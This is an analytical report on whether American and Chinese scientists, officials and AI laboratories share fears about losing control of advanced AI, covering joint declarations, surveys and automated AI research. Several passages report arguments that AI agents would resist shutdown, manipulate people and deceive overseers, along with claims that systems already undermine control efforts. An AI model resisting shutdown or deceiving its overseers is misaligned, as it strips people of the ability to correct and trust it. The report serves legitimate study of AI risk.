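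According to IDAIS, the Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the AI researcher Zeng Yi, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Several came from industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The Americans were mostly academics, such as Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the US government signed. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic.

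By July 2025, when the group met in Shanghai, its members were describing the danger as present. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed this time, as did Dan Hendrycks, MAIM's co-author, and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the meeting, attended but isn't on the list of signatories, and neither is Zeng Yi. Either man may have had reasons unrelated to the text.

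The group then turned to a more immediate problem at its London meeting in April 2026, where members warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration, which mentions loss of control only as one of the challenges still ahead. This may be a sensible order of priorities, or the scientists may have found that governments listen more readily to warnings about hackers. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has Chinese contributors, still has a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

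The most drastic proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, in October 2025. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao among the signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin. By mid-2026 the statement had more than 134,000 signatures.

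Most of the people building the most advanced systems did not sign the October 2025 superintelligence statement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signatories, none of them from the companies' leadership. It found no signatories at xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang Peng of Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only chief executive to sign among the eight companies it checked.

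A signature on this statement is weak evidence of what the signer believes about control. Someone who thinks superintelligence can never be safe could sign it, and so could someone who expects scientists to solve the problem in ten years and wants to wait until then.

Chinese names have become more common on these documents. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) found three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin and Tsinghua's Zhan Xianyuan. The growth since then shows that more prominent Chinese scientists are willing to sign, but it is weak evidence of what the thousands who weren't asked believe.

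### Why they disagree about control

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and will seek more control to achieve those goals (Yicai Global, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He said people won't be able to simply turn the agents off, because they will be good at manipulation. Bengio made a similar argument to the US Senate in 2023, saying that an AI effectively has a survival objective if its goal implies that it must keep running. He warned that a powerful system could do severe damage if it found a loophole in a badly specified goal, and that people might get only a few chances to set the goal correctly.

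Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't on any of the IDAIS lists. He argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves. Hinton and Bengio's concern doesn't depend on such a desire. An AI told to run a power grid can't do so while switched off, so if it is a good enough planner, it might resist being switched off even if it doesn't care about its own existence. The main disagreement is whether engineers can specify goals that reliably prevent this.

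Some people who work on the problem every day are pessimistic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is probably the most alarmed of the prominent Chinese scientists. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, and that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. He has often said that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants.

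Zeng made his case to a much larger Chinese audience on 9 January 2026, in a published conversation with Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) has excerpts in English. Zeng thinks developers can handle ordinary problems, such as leaks of private data and disinformation, by attacking their own systems, fixing the flaws and testing again. He sees superintelligence as a different kind of problem. He thinks people couldn't follow its thoughts, and that its abilities could amplify even a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He also expects the main current method of instilling values, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to fail with a superintelligence. He concludes that it is better to "slow down a bit".

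Zeng doubts that rules imposed from outside will control a superintelligence. Unusually, he hopes it will develop empathy, altruism and moral intuition of its own. Such a system might be safe, but its safety would depend on its own choice to be good, whereas Xi has called for AI that is "always under human control". In April 2026, at the panel with Senator Sanders, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

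Andrew Yao is more hopeful. He has signed nearly every joint statement, and in June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". But a month later he told an audience in Shanghai that people everywhere could enjoy a better life as long as they implemented safety governance well, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, tends to talk about institutions. At the Sanders panel he complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI fairly lists all three men as worried about superhuman AI, but they would probably want different things from a treaty.

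Other senior Chinese scientists take the danger seriously and think engineering can deal with it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers years of speeches and papers, most of them in Chinese, by three of these scientists.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory. He signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models, and the Beijing red lines a year later. By 2025 he was saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness. Logogram notes that his academy hasn't produced much safety research.

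Zhou Bowen thinks safety should improve as fast as capability. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line it would make on a graph of safety against capability. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He also wants engineers to design AI to be safe from the start. SafeWork-R1 is one of the laboratory's main attempts at such a model, but Logogram found that its training doesn't obviously differ from that of standard models.

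Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, sees a conflict between intelligence and control. He argues that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent, so people can't expect complete obedience. In 2022 he remarked that people had already lost control of machines while these were still rudimentary. By this he meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, and he believes a new generation of AI that combines data with explicit knowledge could fix much of that. (Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him some reason to stress the problem.)

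Some scholars also dismiss superintelligence as new rhetoric or a form of entertainment, 杨庆峰 (2026) reports in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the solution of ontological puzzles"). Yang, a philosopher at Fudan University, thinks this attitude leads the discussion astray. Scholars outside computer science may have other worries, such as foreign dominance. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, an April 2024 review of several Chinese texts, Arcesati and Creemers found two academics warning that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony, and that Western countries might manipulate public opinion.

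The disagreement therefore exists within both countries. Zeng's view is closer to Hubinger's than to Huang's, and many people in Beijing would agree with an American who trusts engineers to build safeguards in time. A list of famous names doesn't show how many people agree with each of them.

### A search that could only find agreement

The best-known attempt to compare the two countries' experts has this problem. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements by scientists, officials and company leaders. To find Chinese statements, they started with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, found related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched for those. They favoured senior academics and people likely to advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements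 that had no English version.

Wasil and Durgin found very similar fears in China and the United States. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, a leading Chinese network security expert, warned in 2020 about systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". U.S. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too large to ignore. One difference Wasil and Durgin found was that Chinese AI safety standards cover content that threatens the Communist Party or "core Socialist values".

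Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they weren't trying to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 experts in one country fear losing control of AI, and only 20 of 1,000 in another. A researcher who collected ten worried quotations from each would end up with two similar lists. The method shows that the fear exists in both the United States and China, but it can't show how common the fear is, however many quotations a researcher collects. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

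*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) took a more systematic approach, coding 44 American and Chinese documents and rating the two countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. It then analyzed only the topics with strong or moderate agreement. That is reasonable for finding topics diplomats could discuss, but the topics with weak agreement are more useful for judging whether the two sides share a belief.

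### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can in principle include researchers who don't give speeches. The largest survey of AI researchers is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and obtained 4,260 usable responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

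An earlier survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, seems to show the opposite. The group asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction.

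The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which are certain to exist next year. Asking people about extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. If they can name only one worry, the survey misses their other concerns, and most people would also appear unconcerned about nuclear war.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers one explanation for the range of opinion. Many of the AI experts surveyed knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least concerned. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people. Or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, in which case teaching the subject to everyone else would change few minds.

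None of this settles whether Chinese researchers differ from American ones. O'Donovan and colleagues had roughly 940 respondents working in the United States and 300 in China, about a quarter and 8% of those who gave a country. That would be enough for a rough comparison, but they compared answers by gender, employer and general attitudes, not by country. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study, has even less data for such a comparison. It consulted 272 experts, and of those whose region was recorded, 91 were in North America and 17 in all of Asia.

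Another problem is that these opinions are old. The researchers gave them before AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories, and two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Field and colleagues conducted more recent interviews and asked directly about automated research, but they conducted too few to compare the two countries.

### Students and the public

The most useful Chinese survey is of students. For the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, two researchers at Peking University polled 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua between 18 and 20 April 2024. Many future officials and engineers study at these universities, China's two most prestigious. The researchers took several questions from American polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, so that they could compare the answers.

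| Question | Elite Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, mostly 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction: 44% said very or somewhat likely |
| Should developers pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 35% agreed, 43% disagreed | Rethink Priorities: 51% in favour, 25% against |
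| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | Rethink Priorities: 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% agreed, 6% disagreed | Rethink Priorities: 70% in favour, 21% against |
| Do you worry about AI's effects in your daily life? | 31% worried, 49% did not | Rethink Priorities: 72% worried little or not at all |

The students look much less afraid of extinction than the American public and less willing to pause AI. But they seem more worried about AI in daily life, though they had a neutral option that some may have chosen instead of another answer. A party that measured "concern about AI" with only one of these questions could find either group more concerned, depending on the question it chose.

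Even the students' views on extinction depended on how the researchers asked. When students ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks from AI by how much each concerned them, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance. They evidently thought AI was unlikely to wipe people out, but that it would be very bad if it did.

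Comparing elite students with a whole public also mixes up nationality with education. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports two American polls that used the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This gap of about 30 points within one country is larger than the 27-point gap between the Chinese students and American adults in the table. Some of the apparent difference between China and America may therefore be a difference between top students and everyone else.

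Surveys give better evidence that Chinese people are more optimistic than Americans about AI in general. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. But people's optimism about AI is weak evidence of whether they think it can be controlled. They can love AI products and still believe that a superintelligence would escape, as Hinton more or less does, or loathe AI for taking jobs while assuming that it will always do what its owners want.

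None of these polls measured whether respondents believe humans could still correct or shut down an AI far more capable than they are, which is the belief that matters for a red line. But students who overwhelmingly want their government to regulate AI, and mostly don't want a pause, probably expect regulation to work. In a poll by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, 91% of Chinese respondents supported mandatory rules on ethics and safety for AI models used in public services, but only 27% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. These results fit the optimism about control in Xi's speeches, though the respondents may have been thinking about chatbots rather than superintelligence.

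Most of the students did support one part of the case for a shared red line. About 61% disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between the United States and China. If the Chinese version used *anquan* for "safely", a word that covers both safety and security, some of them may have been thinking about cyberattacks or war.

Recent American polls cover rivalry and catastrophe more than control. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. *AI and the Future of National Security*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), drew on 111 current and former officials, military officers and other experts. IST asked them for the highest probability of an AI-caused catastrophe they would accept while still pushing for American leadership. IST's *Safety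 Takes a Back Seat* reported that 61% thought the actual probability had already reached that level. A "catastrophe" could be a terrorist's AI-designed virus, so these respondents don't necessarily doubt that AI can be controlled. They answered before the summer's incidents, which the report's lead author expects would have influenced the results.

### Translation, self-censorship and sampling

Translation can make two groups seem to agree when they don't, and it can also hide real agreement. The student researchers used the Chinese for "frontier AI" where an American question had "transformative AI", because the literal term isn't common in Chinese. Readers of the two versions may have had quite different systems in mind. Chinese scientists also discuss AI "consciousness" in ways that puzzle English readers. Logogram examines a 2021 paper, co-written by Huang Tiejun, in which the word sometimes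 seems to mean an ability to learn efficiently and sometimes a tendency to evade human control. An English reader who takes the word literally might dismiss the paper as science fiction and miss that it describes a problem American researchers call scheming.

Self-censorship is harder to correct for, because its direction changes. Logogram points out that sensible Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that some repeat messages the authorities have given them. Where the leadership hasn't settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom. So the warnings Zeng and Huang gave before Xi spoke publicly about loss of control in July 2026 are better evidence of sincere belief than similar warnings since, which may just be agreement with him. The students may also have been careful, since they had to use their WeChat accounts to receive payment, but they named surveillance as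 their greatest concern about AI, an answer that a timid person in Beijing would avoid.

Americans also face pressures, though milder ones. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's warning as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. An employee who owns shares has reasons both to keep quiet and to boast about the product's power.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey only in English and recruited people who had published in English. Chinese researchers who meet both conditions are more likely to have read Western arguments about AI risk, so the sample may well overstate how worried Chinese researchers are. The scientists who attend IDAIS may be unrepresentative in the same way. The evidence is consistent with either a large gap or no gap between the two research communities.

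### Influence on the two governments

Congress has listened to worried scientists more than the White House has. Bengio testified to the Senate, and Beyer cited Hinton as a reason to take extinction seriously. The executive branch backed the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, but not the second. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts and then "declined to sign the final version", according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). He called the decision largely symbolic. It seems to have reflected the administration's views, since Trump was dismissing predictions of catastrophe as unscientific seven months later.

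Chinese scientists have better access to their country's top leaders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and he, Yao and Fu Ying hold leading positions in the country's AI safety institute. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist from Xi'an, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he warned in Shanghai that July that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. Hinton also met Chen Jining, a Politburo member who runs Shanghai, in July, but the official account doesn't specify which risks they discussed.

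Some of the scientists' language has reached official documents. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 wrote that AI already shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. China's leaders may understand such phrases differently from the people who introduced them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati says it isn't clear that the leaders share the safety researchers' fear of misaligned AI.

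Xiaomeng Lu, writing in the same collection, explains Beijing's change of tone with little reference to the scientists' arguments. She says officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models were well behind, and became more interested as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, progress in Chinese laboratories may change the leaders' minds more than another declaration would.

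## How AI laboratories in each country see AI that builds AI

Leading AI laboratories in both countries now use AI to build AI, but as recently as spring 2026 American and Chinese researchers tended to describe its future differently. Many Americans expected AI to take over programming and research and so improve itself, perhaps very quickly. Many Chinese researchers expected it to improve by learning from the physical world, which takes longer. A red line on automated AI research fits the American account much better than the Chinese one. By the end of 2026 the difference had narrowed, because several Chinese companies were automating their own work and some had adopted the American term for it.

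### The software loop

In the usual American account, AI that builds AI starts with AI writing code. Building a model takes a huge amount of programming and many routine experiments, so a laboratory that can hand this work to AI agents can try far more ideas. Some of those ideas produce a better model, which does the work better, and eventually people may not be able to check the work fast enough.

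Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company in June 2026, argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. Brilliant new ideas also matter, it argues, but they arrive years apart. Favaro and Clark think AI will probably enter a period of doing most of the research while people choose the direction. They fear a loss of control if AI later designs its own successors, but allow that the trend might stall or that well-behaved models might solve the safety problem themselves.

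Much of Anthropic's evidence concerns research that people have already specified. In one test, a model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run faster. Anthropic's best model sped the code up roughly threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

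The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

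OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. OpenAI has a target date for an automated researcher, but it also wrote that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily justify pursuing rapid self-improvement.

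AI had written most of the code in 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes by September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) ("AI has begun to 'improve itself'. Are we really finished?"). But only 11.9% of requests to add code to the company's shared codebase counted as fully autonomous, a category that allowed up to two rounds of human instructions. On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind said that self-improvement was working inside Google, meaning that one generation of AI helped to design, develop and test the next, which is a much lower standard than full automation. The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that Congress bar companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor.

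The share of code that AI writes makes a laboratory look more automated than it is. AI led only 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, and the company found no category of this work in which AI was fully autonomous, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026) ("Anthropic discloses AI development indicators"). Still, more than 30,000 AI agents were simultaneously doing research and engineering at Anthropic, according to Сизов's *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (2026).

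### A slower loop through the physical world

*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a different view that was common among Chinese scientists and executives in spring 2026. They too expected AI to improve itself on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. But they thought it would have to act in the physical world and learn from the results. Qian breaks this process into three steps.

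The first step is to build a system that takes in images, sound and other data as well as text, and can predict how the world will respond to its actions. Yan Junjie, chief executive of the Chinese company MiniMax, says AGI is inherently multimodal, meaning it must handle many kinds of data. The predictive part, called a world model, predicts the next state of the world, such as where a cup will land if a robot knocks it off a table, much as a language model predicts the next word. The Beijing Academy of AI forecast that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, regards them as one path among several.

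The second step is to give the system a body. Andrew Yao thinks AI needs robots to understand the physical world. Wang Zhongyuan, who directs the Beijing Academy of AI, thinks AGI must be able to interact with people in that world, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory places physical interaction at the last stage of AGI's development. Zhang Bo, who began working on robots of this kind in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from conversations with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from the physical one. Zhu Songchun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also hopes that machines living among people will learn values from human examples, in which case the process that makes AI more capable might also make it easier to trust.

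In the third step, the results of physical action go back into training. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, known in English as Eddie Wu, argues that a fixed stock of data limits AI to what people have already expressed. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" in which hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks and record what happens. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed a robot that would keep updating its memory, its underlying model and even its goals. (A safety researcher would probably want to hear more about the goals.)

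Qian doesn't claim that everyone in China agrees. DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known Chinese laboratory, works on multimodal AI without much apparent interest in robots, and Zhipu has put coding agents at the centre of its plans. Google DeepMind builds world models too. The main disagreement is about how far AI can get through software alone. Anthropic expects robotics to advance quickly after AI learns to improve itself, because more capable AI would help design the robots. Zhang Bo expects the highest levels of intelligence to come only after AI has learned to act in the physical world. If Anthropic is right about the order, the dangerous part of the process will happen before robots are needed, so waiting for robots won't slow it down.

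### How scarce chips may shape the belief

Chinese companies can't get as many advanced chips as their American rivals. If coding agents were the quickest route to AGI, this shortage would probably keep China in second place. If robots and data from the physical world mattered more, China's factories would be a great advantage, and AGI might take long enough to develop for Chinese chipmakers to catch up. Qian suspects that the shortage, the government's interest in practical uses and sincere conviction have reinforced one another. The same suspicion applies to Americans, who have plenty of chips but fewer factories and believe in a future that depends on chips.

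At a January 2026 panel in Beijing, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Chinese developers complained about a shortage of computing power. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said Chinese companies used most of their computing power to deliver current projects, while OpenAI had enough to explore new designs. Lin thought AI could handle most on-screen tasks within the year and that the more exciting work over the next three to five years would combine agents with robots. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to make AI more intelligent.

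The belief may be correct even though it is convenient. People with few chips have good reason to look for methods that need fewer, and they may find some that competitors with more chips missed. But a belief that depends partly on a shortage of chips could change quickly if the shortage eased. By September 2026, Zhipu was running its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, and Tang was talking about self-improvement in much the same terms as OpenAI. The chips may not be the reason, since every American laboratory had also spent the summer talking about self-improvement.

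### What Chinese laboratories do

Chinese laboratories were automating their work well before they called it self-improvement. Qian reports that in February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies saw as purely commercial and uninterested in AGI, said AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Anthropic reported a similar share three months later, although the two companies may have counted different things.

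In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that recorded how AI agents used tools in real tasks and fed the recordings directly back into training. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. That count doesn't show how good the designs were, but a system that searches for better neural networks is doing AI research.

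Neither MiniMax nor the institute used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent, 递归自我改进. The institute spoke of a "self-evolving closed loop" and linked its work to the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automated programming saves money whether or not the people paying for it believe in AGI.

Zhipu has since adopted the American vocabulary. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) ("Zhipu's Tang Jie discloses first RSI progress") reported that Tang Jie posted on X on 17 September 2026 about the company's first results in self-improvement. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie posts: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"), one of the company's models had spent two weeks improving the software that serves it to users and tripled the amount of work the system could handle. Tang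 wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement (RSI) but that "the smallest loop" already existed. People still set the goals, built the environment that gave the model feedback and reviewed every high-risk change.

Giving the agent useful feedback was the hard part. A 20% slowdown alone doesn't show which layer is at fault or what to test next, and each full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built quick checks that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option ran faster under which conditions. Using these checks, the agent found that one piece of code was doing the same calculation four times and rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast.

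Zhipu's work is a long way from an AI that designs its successor. 凤凰网 describes three barriers to an intelligence explosion: the lack of fast, cheap and objective tests, diminishing returns, and the slow physical work of building data centres and making chips. Zhipu has got past the testing barrier for the software that serves a model, where it was lowest. That software is unusually easy to improve automatically because most changes can be judged by timing it, whereas a new research idea may take months to test.

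Zhipu intends to continue developing AI that improves itself. A week before Tang's post, the company had raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% of it for recursive self-improvement. It plans to train each new generation of its models in environments built by the previous generation, partly on data that the models produce and check themselves. Tang has talked about self-improvement in terms that an OpenAI executive could have used. In early November, Tang called it a critical path to AGI and said it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

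Tencent is harder to classify. In July it released Hyra-1.0, which 凤凰网's *腾讯发布科学发现智能体Hyra-1.0* (2026) ("Tencent releases scientific discovery agent Hyra-1.0") describes as an agent that can recursively improve itself. Hyra set records for training small language models quickly and for optimising code that runs on AI chips. But Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, doesn't sound as if he expects an explosion. In January he told the Beijing panel that AI was already helping to write the code it runs on, and called this "less of a sudden leap and more of a gradual evolution". Deng's *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (2026) reports that he described the AI race in June as a "long-term game". Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reports that when users asked in November whether Tencent could catch up despite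 restrictions on chips, his team answered that it was making the most of what it had.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September paper by 35 Chinese researchers, sets out five levels of AI self-improvement (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). At the top level, AI can change the process by which it improves. The contributors came from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others (爱范儿, *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么*, 2026). Other Chinese researchers are unimpressed, including one who said in 钛媒体's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分* ("The RSI concept is overheated, says a working researcher: part of it is hype") that he was not panicking.

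### Human-level AI or superintelligence?

Some Chinese leaders talk as if AI will stop at human level, or as if the question hardly matters. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave Americans to think about superhuman existence. If this were the general view, Chinese optimism about control would be easier to defend, because human-level AI sounds much easier to control than superintelligence.

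Eddie Wu contradicted it in a speech to Alibaba's annual conference in September 2025, which Afra reproduces in full in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*. Wu said AGI now seemed inevitable and was only the beginning. AI would first learn from people, then assist them and finally surpass them. In the last stage, it would connect directly to data from the real world, build the infrastructure for its own retraining and upgrade its own architecture. Wu predicted that this would lead to artificial superintelligence and a "singularity", after which technology would advance beyond imagination. Like the loop Qian describes, Wu's begins with the physical world, but its outcome is roughly the same as in the American account.

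Wu also had a commercial motive. Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan over three years in computing infrastructure, and the newsletter editor who introduced the transcript thought this investment and the company's growing cloud business explained Wu's remarks better than any change in belief. American executives have the same incentive to make big promises, so it would be inconsistent to believe them and dismiss Wu. Another sign that Chinese executives take the possibility seriously is that Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, which suggests he thinks it could be built.

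The claim that Chinese companies expect only human-level AI is therefore wrong as a general rule, though these examples don't show how many expect more. The larger difference between Wu and his American counterparts is that he expressed no fear. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders describe AI that improves itself and worry about keeping control of it. Wu described similar AI and imagined every person commanding the power of a hundred AI chips, but never mentioned that the AI might not obey.

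On the January panel, Lin Junyang said that as AI began to act on its own initiative, he worried more about what it might do than what it might say. He compared developing AI to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He still considered it a critical next step for AI to learn by itself and act on its own initiative.

### What this means for a red line

An American analyst who searched Chinese publications for "recursive self-improvement" would have missed MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, but would then have found Tencent's Hyra, which had mostly improved small, well-defined pieces of code. The term was therefore a poor guide to how much of AI development a laboratory had automated. It would be more useful to know who chooses the experiments, how often people have to step in, and whether a new model's training can go ahead without human approval. OpenAI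 and Anthropic publish some of this information about themselves, but MiniMax's 80% figure covers none of it.

It is also hard to decide where to draw the line. If it forbade AI from writing most of a laboratory's code, Google, Anthropic and MiniMax would already have crossed it. If it forbade only research with no people involved, it would have the same loophole as the IDAIS line, since a few employees could approve whatever the agents proposed. Lin expects AI training to become a standardised process, and engineers who think of it that way might see the last step towards full automation as just another gain in efficiency.

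Beliefs about speed matter at least as much. If an AI system could improve only after thousands of robots had spent months gathering experience, engineers could examine each version before starting on the next, and they would have years to develop better safeguards. Control looks easy on that schedule, even to someone with little confidence in today's safety methods. A laboratory that expects a new generation every few weeks has far less time to find and fix mistakes. Some Chinese optimism about control may therefore rest on an expectation of slow progress, and evidence of fast progress could weaken it even if nobody changed their mind about what goals AI systems would have.

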